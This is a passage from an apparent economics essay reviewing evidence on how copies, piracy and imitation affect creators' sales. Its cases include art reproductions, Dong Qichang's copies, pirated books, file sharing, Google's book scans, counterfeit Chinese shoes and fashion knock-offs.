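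The case of Thomas Kinkade, an American painter of glowing cottages, shows that a rights holder can get into trouble without any piracy. In the 1990s and 2000s, his company sold reproductions on canvas, many of them in numbered editions, through independently owned galleries. Some former gallery owners later complained that the company had saturated the market and undercut them by selling through discount outlets. In 2006, arbitrators awarded two of them $860,000 because the company had failed to disclose important information before the owners invested. The award therefore does not prove that oversupply ruined the galleries.

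But the owners' complaint fits the theory. A reproduction in a numbered edition of several thousand, by an artist who releases many such editions, is not very scarce. Anyone who paid a gallery's full price believing it was scarce would have had good reason to feel cheated on seeing a similar one at a discount store. Any losses would have fallen first on dealers and collectors, and on Kinkade only later, if they stopped buying.

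### How copies lost their standing

Benhamou and Ginsburgh argue that low regard for copies is fairly recent. Renaissance collectors welcomed copies that could stand in for originals, and the poet Petrarch bought them when the original was not for sale. The Duke of Lerma acquired 1,431 paintings between 1599 and 1606, buying many in sets, including 240 portraits of popes. Charles I of England, who knew a lot about art, sent a copyist to Spain to reproduce works by Titian.

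Opinion gradually turned against copies from the late eighteenth century on. Benhamou and Ginsburgh list likely reasons, including the opening of public museums, the discovery that most famous ancient marbles were Roman copies of Greek ones, the Romantic idea of the artist as a lone genius, and the invention of photography. In the nineteenth century, the novelist Émile Zola mocked the successful painter Jean-Léon Gérôme for making pictures merely so that people could reproduce them by the thousand.

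Copies have rarely sold for as much as originals, though. The Dutch figures show a large discount at a time when, by this account, copies were still respectable, and Benhamou and Ginsburgh themselves write that acknowledged copies have always been cheaper. The change seems to be in whether serious collectors want copies at all. Psychologists have since run experiments on why people care so much about having the original.

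The market for copies never disappeared. Christie's began holding special sales of old master copies in Amsterdam in 1994. In 1997 it sold all but one of the 71 paintings it offered, though 11 of 73 went unsold the next year. Christie's excluded copies made after 1940, partly because modern reproduction techniques had made them obsolete.

Better technology did hurt people who painted copies for a living. Benhamou and Ginsburgh cite a study of Vienna that puts the real collapse in demand for hand-painted copies in the 1940s, when mechanical reproductions became good enough for most customers. Changing tastes contributed, since people had also lost interest in the old masters that copyists usually painted. But substitution is plausible here. Someone who wanted a cheap Rubens for the dining room was never going to buy a real one, so the printed version replaced the copyist's work without affecting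 the market for real Rubenses.

### Dong Qichang's copies

In Europe, the maker of a copy is usually unknown, so it is hard to tell whether buyers pay less because the picture is a copy or because they don't know who painted it. Oosterlinck and colleagues avoided this problem by studying Dong Qichang (1555–1636), a Chinese official, painter and calligrapher who copied many earlier masters and often wrote the masters' names on the copies.

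Oosterlinck and colleagues collected data on 3,574 auction sales from 1994 to 2022. The works included Dong's own compositions, Dong's copies of earlier artists, and works that the auction house only "attributed to" Dong because it doubted who had made them. To compare similar works, they used a hedonic regression, which treats the logarithm of a price as the sum of contributions from features such as size, material, seals, documented history and auction house. Being one of Dong's copies added 0.150 to the logarithm of the price, so a copy sold for about 1.16 times (e^0.150) the price of a similar work that Dong composed.

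| | Sales | Median price (2022 yuan) | Difference from Dong's own compositions, other features equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong's own compositions | 2,669 | about 181,000 | |
| Dong's copies of earlier masters | 327 | about 643,000 | 16% more |
| Works of doubtful authorship | 578 | about 29,000 | 42% less |

The median copy sold for about three and a half times as much as the median original composition, but the premium falls to 16% once the regression accounts for other features, which is still clearly different from zero. Buyers paid about 15% more for *lin*, which are close freehand copies, and for *fang*, which are loose adaptations of a master's style. They paid 62% more for *mo*, or tracings, but there were only 11 of those.

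Dong's copies of the painter Ni Zan and the calligrapher Huai Su sold for about 25% more than his own compositions, but his copies of Mi Fu and Wang Xizhi, who are also very famous, did not sell for more. The premium on copies looked similar inside and outside China, but only about 60 of the sales were outside China, too few to rule out a difference.

Copies are therefore not always worth less. The study shows that people will pay as much for a great artist's version of someone else's picture as for the artist's own idea, and they may think about a famous musician's cover of an old song in the same way. But the study compares Dong's copies with his other work, not with the paintings he copied, so it cannot show whether his copies made Ni Zan's own paintings more or less valuable.

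Oosterlinck and colleagues also looked at 202 works by later artists who copied Dong, which is closer to the usual case. On average these sold for less than Dong's originals, although copies by some very famous people, such as the Qianlong Emperor, sold for more. Most of the doubtful works in the main sample, which sold for 42% less, were presented as Dong's own compositions. Buyers paid less for them because they were unsure who made them.

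### Whether reproductions raised the value of originals

Frey's *Art Fakes* makes the most optimistic economic case for copying. Copies spread an artist's work to more people, and Frey argues that this "propagation effect" benefits both the public and the creator of the original. Frey thinks fakes do little harm because buyers can rely on guarantees and on sellers with a reputation to lose. Frey also proposes "art quotations," which would work like academic citations.

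Historians agree that prints helped make artists famous. *Graphic versus Photographic in the Nineteenth-Century Reproduction* (1986) describes prints as having played a major part in popularizing individual artists before photography. But fame does not necessarily raise the price of an artist's paintings, and Frey's case rests on reasoning rather than measured prices.

No study appears to estimate the causal effect of authorized reproductions on the prices of originals. The effect would be hard to estimate because publishers paid to engrave pictures they expected to be popular. A researcher would need some accident that determined which pictures were engraved, such as a publisher going bankrupt halfway through a series.

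The closest estimates concern fakes. In 2009, German police discovered about 1,000 forged sculptures in the style of Alberto Giacometti, who probably made no more than 500 in his lifetime. *To fake or not to fake* (Scorcu, Vici and Zanola, 2021) compares auction prices for 453 Giacometti sculptures from 2000 to 2015 with a general index of sculpture prices. After the discovery, prices fell for most Giacomettis but rose for the most expensive ones, perhaps because wealthy buyers moved toward works with well-documented histories. Both effects faded within a few years.

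The estimates are shaky, since they rest on 16 annual figures and the scandal coincided with a financial crisis. They also measure what happened when people learned about the fakes, so the method cannot detect any effect the thousand sculptures may have had on prices earlier, while some buyers still thought they were real.

Pieter Brueghel the Younger's workshop produced many versions of the same pictures, and buyers had trouble telling his own paintings from copies. In 1997 and 1998, an exhibition toured four countries while its curator was preparing a catalogue that sorted Brueghel's own paintings from the rest. Using difference-in-differences, Radermecker, Ginsburgh and Tommasi (2017) found that the exhibition and news of the catalogue had a significant effect on the market. According to Oosterlinck and colleagues, buyers pay about 60% more for the paintings Brueghel made himself. Copies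 seem to do less damage to originals when people can tell them apart.

Most of the artists who clearly profited from reproductions, including West, Landseer, Martin and Frith, either sold the right to make prints or made the prints themselves. The prints advertised a particular painting by a named artist, and nobody could mistake a small black-and-white engraving for a large oil painting. Licensing work to train an AI model could also earn an artist money, but the resulting pictures would not usually advertise any artist.

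Artists did worse when they lacked one of these advantages. In 1833 someone exhibited an enormous copy of Martin's *Belshazzar's Feast* to paying crowds, and a judge refused to stop it because the law covered only prints. In 1612 the Amsterdam publisher Claes Jansz. Visscher brought out copies of some Antwerp landscape prints with Pieter Bruegel's name on the title page. The prints were popular and widely imitated, but their designer was another artist, whose name is unknown and whom art historians call the Master of the Small Landscapes.

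Even a clearly labeled copy can be passed off as an original. Nelson Rockefeller commissioned replicas of works in his family's collection, and the Rodin replicas were stamped on the base with a copyright symbol, a number and a date. Benhamou and Ginsburgh report that in 1980 a gallery offered one of them as an authentic Rodin after someone had hidden the markings with shoe polish.

The Dutch painters are an exception, since they flourished without controlling copies. But they succeeded by making new pictures that were better than the imports, which is different from profiting when other people copy an artist's work.

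The historical record also consists mostly of success stories. Dealers bought engraving rights when they expected thousands of people to want the print, and the surviving contracts and lawsuits concern those pictures. Many painters made a modest living from portraits, which few people outside the sitter's family would have wanted on their walls. The history of prints can hardly test the theory that copies help obscure artists most, because publishers had little reason to engrave the work of unknown painters.

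## Exact copies: pirated reprints, file sharing and scanned books

Historians of prints rarely have a comparison group, but researchers studying books, operas and recorded music can sometimes use a natural experiment, in which a law, a war or a new technology changed what people could copy in some places and not in others.

### American reprints of British books

From 1790 until the Chace Act of 1891, American copyright law protected only books by American citizens. A publisher in New York could reprint a new novel by Charles Dickens without paying him, and many did. In 1842 Dickens wrote that he had "no hope, whatever" of stopping the practice in his generation, as the economic historian B. Zorina Khan (2024) recounts in *Copyrighting the Cultural Revolution in China and America*.

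American authors objected too, because royalty-free British books might push out their own. Suppose a publisher can print any novel for 40 cents and sell it for 50. The publisher keeps the whole 10 cents on a British novel but only 5 cents on an American novel whose author wants a 5-cent royalty, so the American novel must sell twice as many copies to earn the publisher as much. Henry Wadsworth Longfellow and Harriet Beecher Stowe both lobbied for stronger copyright, and Congress had received petitions on the subject more than 100 times by 1875.

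In *Does Copyright Piracy Pay*, Khan (2004) tested whether the lack of copyright in foreign books hurt American publishers and authors, using 2,658 book prices, the accounts of a major publisher and data on 1,367 literary authors who worked between 1790 and 1920. Khan found no sign in the prices that American books suffered from competition with cheaper foreign ones. Pirated books by Europeans tended to sell for more than copyrighted books by Americans. The lack of copyright did not reduce publishers' profits, and Khan found no evidence that it discouraged Americans from becoming writers.

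Foreigners made up two-thirds of bestselling fiction writers between 1790 and 1829. But American writers became much more successful after the 1830s, decades before the law changed, and by the early twentieth century most bestselling authors were American. Khan thinks this long shift may have happened naturally or may owe something to the new law.

Khan concludes that the United States benefited from piracy while it was a developing country, because the public got access to more books. It started protecting foreigners' copyrights in 1891, when it had begun to produce books and other works worth protecting abroad. This timing makes 1891 a poor natural experiment. If Congress changed the law because American writing was already thriving, a simple before-and-after comparison would make the law look responsible for success that preceded it.

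American Heritage's *Copywrong* takes the opposite view, blaming the lack of international copyright for the money troubles of Herman Melville and Edgar Allan Poe. Both accounts could be partly right, since competition that barely affects the average writer can still badly hurt a few. But Melville's *Moby-Dick* also sold poorly for other reasons. Nobody can count the books that people would have written if publishers had paid American authors more. In a later survey, *Cliometric Approaches to Creativity*, Khan (2023) writes that research on copyright is less conclusive than research on patents.

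Khan's data cover American authors, not the British authors whose books American publishers were reprinting. Some British authors were paid. In *Courtesy Paratexts*, the legal scholar Robert Spoo (2017) describes the "courtesy of the trade," an informal arrangement in which American publishers respected one another's claims to foreign books and paid the authors although no law required it. By not competing over the same title, they avoided driving its price down to the cost of printing.

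Some writers cite these payments as evidence that authors may not need copyright much. Liebowitz (2016) reexamined the evidence in *Paradise Lost or Fantasy Island* and was skeptical. The payments depended on publishers keeping rivals out, and the arrangement largely broke down in the 1870s, when new firms began selling very cheap reprints of whatever they liked. The arrangement also did little for foreign authors whom no American publisher was eager to print.

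### Copyright and Italian opera

American authors already had copyright in their own books, so Khan's study shows what happened when other people's work was free to copy. Opera composers in eighteenth-century Italy had no copyright. A theater paid a composer to write a new opera, but once other theaters had the score, they could stage it without paying the composer.

Napoleon's armies changed this in some parts of Italy. In 1801, Lombardy and Venetia got a copyright law modeled on France's. States that later came under French control received Napoleon's civil code, which did not include copyright. The timing of French control depended on battles, so composers and theater owners probably did not influence which states got the law.

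Giorcelli and Moser's *Copyrights and Creativity* (2020) compares changes in opera production between states with and without copyright. An earlier draft describes about 2,600 operas that premiered in eight states between 1770 and 1900. In the states with copyright, the number of new operas rose significantly, to more than double the usual rate before. These states also produced more operas that were popular at the time and more that lasted, which the researchers measured partly by whether recordings were still on sale two centuries later.

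It makes sense that copyright would affect how long operas lasted. A composer who is paid only once has little financial reason to care whether anyone stages the opera 20 years later, unlike one who earns something from each new production.

But some of the gain may have come at the expense of other states. The draft reports that copyright attracted composers from elsewhere in Italy. If a composer who writes one opera a year moves from Naples to Milan, Lombardy gains an opera and Naples loses one. The gap between them grows by two while Italy's total stays the same, so the comparison would overstate how much copyright increased that total. The draft also found much weaker evidence that longer copyright terms helped.

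Longer copyright certainly costs readers something. After Britain extended copyright in 1814, book prices rose substantially.

The American and Italian results are fairly consistent. Creators seem to produce less when they lose control of their own work, but free copies of a foreign competitor's work may do much less harm. Still, we should be careful about drawing a general rule from two cases, one about novels in a growing country and the other about operas that needed an orchestra and a cast.

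### File sharing and record sales

Napster, a program that let people copy songs from one another's computers, appeared in 1999. American record revenue peaked that year and then fell for more than a decade. Record companies blamed file sharing, but DVDs, video games and a weak economy were also possible causes.

In *The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales*, Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2007) matched 1.75 million downloads from 17 weeks in late 2002 to American sales of 680 albums, the most direct data available at the time. They used German school holidays as an instrumental variable, since Germany supplied about one in six of the files that Americans downloaded. When German students were at home, more files were available, so Americans could download more easily. The holidays should not otherwise affect how many CDs Americans buy.

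Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf found no statistically significant effect of downloads on sales, and concluded that file sharing could not be the main reason for the fall in record sales.

Liebowitz wrote several critiques, arguing that German holidays could hardly have affected American downloading much, since Americans could get the same popular songs from many other people. If the holidays barely changed the number of downloads, an estimate that uses them as an instrument will be unreliable. His older point about fashion also applies, since comparing albums could miss a fall in total sales.

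Liebowitz instead compared 99 American cities between 1998 and 2003. Cities where more people had internet access saw larger falls in record sales, and he estimated that file sharing could account for the whole decline. This approach can detect a fall in total sales, but some of the fall may be due to people spending time and money on other online activities, such as email and games, rather than to downloading.

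Rob and Waldfogel (2006), in *Piracy on the High C's*, asked American college students which albums they had bought and which they had downloaded. Each downloaded album reduced purchases by about a fifth of an album, though possibly by much more. In a smaller group at the University of Pennsylvania, downloading cut average spending on recent hit albums from $126 to $100 per student but raised consumer surplus by $70 per student. The students gained much more than the sellers lost, as in the example of the digital artwork and its free copy. But students download a lot and have little money, so these figures may not hold for other people.

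The same two economists surveyed about 500 students on their movie viewing in *Piracy on the Silver Screen* (2007). A student's first free viewing of a movie replaced about one paid viewing, while watching it again for free replaced only about a fifth of one. In a similar study of Chinese consumers, who watched about three-quarters of their movies without paying, Bai and Waldfogel (2012) estimated that each free viewing replaced only 0.14 paid ones.

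Later reviews mostly agreed with Liebowitz that file sharing reduced sales. Smith and Zentner (2016) concluded that nearly all empirical studies find that file sharing caused "a substantial decrease" in sales (quoted in Nagaraj and Reimers). These studies used data from surveys, cities, countries and individual albums. Each method has weaknesses, but it is unlikely that nearly all their errors would point the same way by chance.

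Studies of enforcement support this view. In January 2012, American authorities suddenly shut down Megaupload, a site that hosted many pirated movies. Danaher and Smith compared 12 countries and found that digital movie sales rose more after the shutdown in countries where people had used the site more. They estimated that the shutdown increased two studios' digital revenue by 6.5% to 8.5%.

Researchers agree less about the size of the loss. In a 2010 review, Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf wrote that many studies attribute as much as a fifth of the fall in music sales to piracy, far less than Liebowitz's estimate. A fifth would still be a large sum, but most of the decline would have had other causes.

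Record companies also warned that people would stop making music. In two papers on the supply of new music after Napster, Waldfogel found no evidence that its quantity or quality had fallen. Sales of existing music can fall without reducing the supply of new music, because the same technology that made copying cheap also made recording and distribution cheap. A band that expects to earn half as much from an album may still make one if it costs a tenth as much to record. Waldfogel's result leaves open whether there would have been even more new music without piracy.

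### Did the money move to concerts?

People who defended file sharing often said that musicians would make up the lost income by touring, since concerts can't be downloaded. The economist Alan Krueger calculated that the average price of an American concert ticket rose 82% between 1996 and 2003, while consumer prices rose 17%. Krueger suggested that bands had once kept tickets cheap because concerts sold albums, and had less reason to do so once fewer people paid for albums. But these figures start three years before Napster, so file sharing can't be the only cause.

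In a more direct test of the idea, Mortimer, Nosko and Sorensen (2012) found in *Supply Responses to Digital Distribution* that file sharing reduced album sales but increased concert revenue for lesser-known artists, perhaps because more people had heard of them. It had almost no effect on stars' concert revenue. The sales model predicts roughly this difference between obscure and known creators, except that here the new buyers paid for concert tickets.

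According to Nagaraj and Reimers, an unpublished 2017 paper by Jeremy Watson, *What is the Value of Re-use?*, found that concert performances increase music sales.

Higher concert revenue doesn't necessarily reach the people who lost album sales. Songwriters who don't perform get little from a tour apart from fees for the use of their songs, and record companies traditionally got nothing. A touring band could earn more overall while its producer and label lost money.

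### Google's scans of Harvard's books

Google started its book-scanning project with Harvard and several other libraries in the mid-2000s. Authors and publishers sued, arguing partly that people who could read books online would not buy them. Google replied that the scans would help people find books to buy. Nagaraj and Reimers tested the two arguments using an unusually good natural experiment at Harvard's Widener Library.

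Harvard was worried about copyright, so it let Google scan only books whose copyright had expired, which for American books meant those published before 1923. Google scanned the books from 2005 to 2009, and anyone could then read the full text online for free. A Harvard official who had run the collaboration told the researchers that books went to Google "shelf by shelf," regardless of subject. Library records support this. For example, 73% of the scanned books in one section of the stacks were scanned in July 2007. So whether Google scanned a particular book in 2006 or 2008 was largely a matter of chance.

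Nagaraj and Reimers matched 9,204 English-language books to US print sales records from 2003 to 2011. Google had scanned 3,267 of these books. The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare the scanned books with books in the same part of the library that Google scanned later or not at all.

Scanning increased a book's sales by about 4.8%. It also raised the chance that a book sold at least one copy in a given year by 7.7 percentage points, or nearly 50%. The books' sales had followed similar trends before scanning, and the increase began soon afterwards.

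Most of the unscanned books were newer and still in copyright, which could have skewed the comparison. But when the researchers looked only at books out of copyright, which Google scanned at different times, the increase was 5.2%. When they compared scanned books with unscanned ones next to them on the shelf, which usually covered the same subject, it was 6.3%.

The increase depended on how well the book had sold before the project began:

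| Copies sold in 2003 and 2004 | Share of titles | Estimated change in sales after scanning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | about +5% |
| 1 to 500 | 3.1% | about +36% |
| More than 500 | 5.0% | about −12%, but not clearly different from zero |

Popular books showed no clear benefit, perhaps because readers already knew about them. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate loss or a small gain.

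If Google had scanned one of an author's books, the author's unscanned books also sold about 11% more copies than they otherwise would have, although this estimate is imprecise too. The increase is consistent with people discovering authors through the scans.

About half of the overall increase in sales came from new editions. Scanning led to about two extra editions of each book per year, almost all from small publishers, which can't search for forgotten books as easily as large ones. The new editions were no cheaper than the old ones. After the researchers accounted for the number of editions, the effect of scanning on sales fell to 2.6%. They think this remaining effect comes from readers finding books more easily.

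At Harvard, the scans seem to have replaced some borrowing. Loans of scanned books fell by about 5%, and the chance that anyone borrowed a given book in a year fell by 6.1 percentage points. The fall was larger among borrowers with no Harvard affiliation, who probably had more trouble getting books from the library.

The researchers also looked at recent books on Amazon, which lets shoppers search the text of some books and read short extracts. The searchable books had better sales ranks than other books by the same authors. But authors and publishers choose which books to make searchable, and they may choose the ones they expect to sell, so this comparison is much weaker than the evidence from Harvard.

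The main study also provides little evidence about living authors. The scanned books were in the public domain, so publishers could bring out new editions without paying for the rights. Most of the authors had been dead for decades, and the extra revenue went to publishers and booksellers. Nagaraj and Reimers note that the effect on new editions would probably be smaller for books in copyright, because publishers would have to negotiate a license first.

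### Why the estimate fell from 35% to 5%

The published increase of 4.8% is about one-seventh of the figure that first got attention. Authors Alliance, a group that had supported Google's side in the lawsuit, welcomed an early draft of the study that put the increase in sales at about 35%.

The main difficulty is that most of these books sell no copies in most years. Economists usually measure percentage changes by taking the logarithm of sales, but zero has no logarithm. Nagaraj and Reimers therefore added one to every figure before taking the logarithm. With this method, a book that goes from zero copies to one counts for much more than a book that goes from 1,000 copies to 1,100:

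ln(1 + 1) − ln(0 + 1) ≈ 0.69, while ln(1,100 + 1) − ln(1,000 + 1) ≈ 0.10

Their average effect was 0.0466, which they converted to 4.8%. You would get almost the same figure if one title in 15 went from selling no copies to selling one a year and no other title changed, so it does not mean that the total number of copies sold rose by 4.8%. The researchers report that adding a number smaller than one makes the estimate larger, because the step from zero to one then counts for even more.

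The published paper also uses Poisson regression, which is designed for counts and can handle zeros without adding anything to them. It gives an increase of about 35%. (The draft may or may not have used the same method.) But the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 80%, partly because a few books account for most of the copies sold.

We can be fairly confident that scanning helped little-known books, since every method the researchers tried on the full set of titles gave a positive effect. The size of the effect is much less certain, because when a few titles sell thousands of copies and most sell none, the estimated percentage can depend more on the choice of model than on what readers did.

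This also affects the study's estimate of the benefit to publishers. Nagaraj and Reimers multiplied average sales of about 5,000 copies per book over nine years by 5% to get 250 extra copies, worth about $3,750 in profit, compared with about $16 to scan the book. But the average is high because of bestsellers, which showed no gain, and the typical book in the sample sold no copies. The calculation therefore probably exaggerates the benefit, though scanning may still have been worth far more than $16 per book.

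### Songs that sample other songs

Musicians often build a new song around a sample, a short piece of an older recording. The copy is exact, but a few seconds won't satisfy someone who wants to hear the old song. A sample should therefore do little to replace the original, and it might remind people that the original exists.

In *Sampling Increases Music Sales*, Schuster, Mitchell and Brown (2019) found that older songs sold more after newer songs sampled them. Schuster had previously studied *All Day*, a free 2010 album on which the musician Girl Talk combined several hundred samples without permission. The sampled songs sold somewhat better in the year after its release, though the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

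Most old songs sell less each year, so it is surprising when their sales rise. But comparing a song's sales before and after it was sampled is weaker evidence than comparing sampled songs with similar unsampled ones. Producers may choose songs that are already coming back into fashion, and sales of those songs might have risen anyway. A general shift in how people buy music could also raise sales of old songs in a particular year.

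It also matters who samples a song. A famous artist usually has to get permission, which the owner can refuse or charge for, so the owner may earn money from both the license and any new sales. If a free album samples the song without permission, the owner earns money only from new sales, if there are any.

### When copies hurt and when they help

A pirated MP3 plays the same song as the CD, often more conveniently, so it is a much closer substitute for the CD than a scanned book is for a printed one. Imke Reimers (2016) studied a publisher that hired a company to get pirated copies of its books taken down from the internet. The takedowns increased e-book sales by about 14% but had no clear effect on print sales, so the pirated files were good substitutes for e-books but not for printed books. Similarly, Chen, Hu and Smith (2019) found that the availability of e-books, which had no free search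 tool like Google's, had no effect on print sales.

Copying can help lesser-known works even when the copy is a good substitute for the original. Laurina Zhang (2018) studied the major record companies' decision to stop using software that prevented people from sharing songs they had bought. Because the companies stopped at different times, Zhang could compare them. Sales rose by about 10% on average and by about 30% for albums that had sold poorly, while the top sellers gained nothing. Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer (2017) found a similar pattern in movie theaters after the shutdown of the file-sharing site Megaupload. Only the biggest films seemed to benefit, and some mid-sized films earned less, perhaps because pirates had been recommending them to people who went to the theater.

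These results help reconcile Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf with their critics. An average effect near zero could result from losses for hits and gains for little-known albums. But hits earn most of the money, so file sharing could help most artists and still reduce the industry's income.

In the sales model, copies bring in buyers only if people can tell who the creator is. A pirated song usually comes with the singer's name, while a sample often doesn't, though listeners can look up the source and fans enjoy doing so. Naming the creator is not enough to prevent harm, since piracy reduced sales of hits even though the copies carried the singer's name. None of these studies compares identical copies with and without a name, so they don't show how much of the gain to obscure creators depends on people knowing whose work it is.

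## Imitations: counterfeit shoes, fashion knock-offs and cloned games

Counterfeit shoes, cheap versions of runway dresses and cloned games are closer to stylistic imitation than pirated songs and scanned books are. The imitator makes a new product but uses the original's name, look or idea to sell it. The imitation is usually worse than the original, or at least different, so some customers have a reason to stay with the original.

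### Fake shoes in China

The most detailed evidence comes from the Chinese shoe market. Qian collected sales records from 31 companies that sold branded shoes in China between 1993 and 2004. Each brand sorted its shoes into three quality tiers, with average prices of about $17, $27 and $43 a pair.

Before 1995, the government agency that policed product quality spent about 11% of its resources on footwear. Then a series of accidents with substandard food, drugs, gas and other products led the agency to concentrate on dangerous goods, and footwear's share fell to 2%. The typical brand had faced no fakes before 1995, but afterwards the average brand faced about 857,000 fake pairs a year. The fakes sold for about $7 a pair and used similarly poor materials, such as synthetic leather, whichever tier of shoe they copied.

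Because counterfeiters prefer popular brands, Qian used companies' ties to the agency as an instrumental variable. After 1995, only companies with such ties could still get help against counterfeiters.

To measure these ties, Qian counted the working days each company waited for an ISO certificate, which shows that it meets international quality standards. The waits ranged from 31 to 303 days. They were barely related to a company's size, sales or shoe quality, but they were much shorter when its managers had studied or worked in the same places as the officials. Six brands had no recorded fakes, and all six had waited 144 days or less.

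The estimates would be wrong if well-connected companies also got other favors that became more valuable after 1995.

After fakes of a brand appeared, it sold about 63% more high-end shoes and about 53% fewer low-end shoes. Sales of mid-tier shoes seem to have fallen slightly, but the estimate is too imprecise to be sure. Qian attributes this pattern to fakes both advertising a brand and competing with it. Someone choosing a $17 shoe may well settle for a $7 fake, but a buyer who wants a good leather boot will not, and may have noticed the brand because of the fakes.

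The gains did not necessarily make up for the losses. According to Qian's figures, high-end shoes brought in about 14% of sales revenue before the fakes arrived, and low-end shoes about 32%. Fakes raised high-end revenue by about 50%, a somewhat smaller increase than in the number of pairs sold. A brand with $100 in revenue before the fakes would have gained $7 on high-end shoes and lost $17 on low-end ones. This rough calculation leaves out the middle tier, brands' new lines, and any difference in profit margins, which may be higher on expensive shoes.

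The brands also opened stores and spent more on advertising in the same years. None had its own stores before 1995, but afterwards they had 684 each on average. New stores could have raised high-end sales even without counterfeits. Qian replies that high-end sales rose most in the year right after the fakes appeared, whereas most of the stores opened later, and that accounting for the number of stores barely changes the results.

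The high-end gain lasted several years and then faded, perhaps because some people blamed the brands for the poor quality of the fakes. The losses in the other tiers lasted longer, though new products made up for some of them.

### Which brands gained most

If fakes work as advertisements, they should help most when people don't know the brand yet, or when they buy shoes to keep up with fashion. Qian's estimates for different groups, converted here into percentages, mostly fit this:

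| | Change in high-end sales | Change in low-end sales |
|---|---|---|
| Dress shoes and women's high boots | +114% | −48% |
| Other shoes | +48% | −54% |
| Brands not officially "renowned" | +99% | −49% |
| Renowned brands | +26% | −59% |
| Newer brands | +95% | −71% |
| Older brands | +17% (not clearly different from zero) | −32% |
| Shoes for younger customers | +93% | −47% |
| Other shoes | +34% | −66% |

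Newer brands nearly doubled their high-end sales but lost about 70% of their low-end sales, the largest loss among the brands. They probably lost so much because few of their customers were loyal enough to refuse a cheap fake. A new brand that made only cheap shoes would presumably have lost sales without any gain at the high end.

Qian also ran experiments in the United States, choosing at random which people saw counterfeit shoes. The effects on what people said they would buy followed the same pattern across the three tiers, and some people took the fakes as a sign that a brand was popular. What people say they would buy is weaker evidence than what they buy, but because of the random assignment, the effects can't be explained by counterfeiters picking brands that are already doing well.

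*The performance effects of creative imitation on original products* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports lab and field experiments in China in which the effect on the original also depended on the quality of the imitation. The imitations combined features of the original with new ones, so they resemble AI imitations more closely than counterfeit shoes do.

Counterfeits also seem to have affected which new shoes the companies made. Lines introduced after the fakes arrived sold for about $45 a pair on average, compared with $32 for existing lines. Qian reports that among brands that started with similar prices and quality, only those that counterfeiters had copied heavily improved their shoes in this way. So imitation may have increased the supply of new products, but it pushed companies toward the expensive end of the market, where counterfeiters could not follow.

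### Remixed designs and cloned games

Counterfeiting is illegal, but some markets openly allow imitation. Thingiverse is a website where people share designs for 3D-printed objects. Users may modify one another's designs and post the results, known as remixes, as long as they link to the original.

Yilmaz, Naumovska and Miric (2023), in *Does imitation increase or decrease demand for an original product?*, used 3D-printable products to study when imitations lead more people to the original than they draw away. They distinguish imitations that suit different tastes from imitations that are better or worse than the original. Suppose someone designs a dragon-shaped phone stand. A cat-shaped remix suits different tastes, so people who find it may follow its link to the original and decide they prefer the dragon. A remix that fixes a weak hinge is better for nearly everyone, so few people who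 see it will want the original.

Yilmaz and colleagues found that demand for the original rose after the first kind of imitation, especially when the original was not well known, and fell after the second. They argue that this applies in markets with so many products that people have never heard of most of them, such as music, e-books and mobile apps.

Yilmaz's (2019) doctoral thesis, *Three Essays on Digital Innovation*, contains what looks like an early version of the study. It follows weekly downloads of 40,710 designs posted in the first half of 2015. Remixed designs got about 33% more downloads after the remix, but they had already been gaining on the other designs, so the comparison was unfair. Yilmaz therefore paired 669 remixed designs with designs that nobody had remixed, matching them on narrow category, week of posting and number of downloads before the remix.

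With this fairer comparison, a remix increased the original's downloads by about 13%. The increase was 31% in the week of the remix and settled at about 11% after a month. The average increase was about 10% for practical categories, such as tools and gadgets, and about 18% for the rest, which include art and fashion. One would expect this difference if people can agree on which tool works best but have different tastes in art. However, the thesis found that even practical designs gained on average, whereas the published article found that an imitation reduced demand for the original when the imitation was better.

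These gains were small in absolute terms. The average design on the site got about three downloads a week, so an extra 13% is about one more download every two or three weeks. The downloads were also free. If people had to pay for each design, more of them would choose one instead of taking both, and Yilmaz expects the benefit to originals would shrink.

Yilmaz could not see whether the same people looked at the remix and then downloaded the original. But originals gained most when many people had viewed the remix, which suggests that viewers followed its link to the original. A sudden craze for, say, a cartoon character could also have increased interest in both designs at once.

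When an eBay seller downloaded more than 2,000 designs from Thingiverse and sold printed copies, many of the designers complained mainly that the seller had not credited them. One designer, Loubie Driggers, posted a 3D-printable sad face with an explanation of what had happened, then posted a happy face after eBay removed the listings.

Game developers face a similar problem, because copyright protects a game's art and code but not its rules. The puzzle game *Threes* went on sale in February 2014 after more than a year of development. A few weeks later, a young Italian programmer released *2048*, a free game with similar rules that became a worldwide hit. The page for *2048* mentioned *Threes*, so some players may have discovered the original that way. But a free game that is easy to learn is also a close substitute for a paid one. No study seems to have measured how clones affect sales of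 the games they imitate.

### Why copying might help fashion

American law protects the names and logos of fashion companies but generally not the cut of a dress. The industry still produces new designs constantly, although the usual theory of copyright predicts that designers without such protection will give up. In the early 2000s, American clothing companies took in more than $173 billion a year, more than the country's film, book publishing and recorded music industries combined.

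Raustiala and Sprigman (2006), in *The Piracy Paradox*, argue that the fashion industry thrives partly because of copying. People buy fashionable clothes partly to stand out, so when cheap copies of a design reach shopping malls, the people who wore it first look for something new. The paper calls this "induced obsolescence." People also learn from the copies what is in style, which the paper calls "anchoring." In the spring of 2005, for example, stores carried dozens or perhaps hundreds of versions of a tiered "bohemian" skirt, so anyone who followed fashion knew what to buy.

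An invented example shows how copying could increase designers' income. Suppose 1,000 people each buy a $500 dress and replace it when it no longer feels special. Without copying, a dress feels special for two years, so designers earn $250,000 a year. With copies everywhere, it feels special for one year, and 200 of the customers switch to copies. The other 800 now spend $400,000 a year, so designers as a group earn more, although they have to come up with new dresses twice as often.

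However, the designer of the first dress has lost 200 sales, and the remaining customers may buy their next dress from someone else. Raustiala and Sprigman accept that copying can hurt particular designers, but they think fashion houses tolerate it because most of them also copy. A house that starts a trend one season may follow someone else's the next, so it can't be sure it would gain from stronger protection.

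In Qian's study, fakes helped sales of the expensive shoes because the fakes were clearly worse. Raustiala and Sprigman instead expect good copies to speed up the fashion cycle more than bad ones, because a copy that looks just like the original makes the original feel ordinary sooner. Both claims can be true because Qian measured sales of the shoes that counterfeiters copied, whereas Raustiala and Sprigman are interested in sales of the designs that come next.

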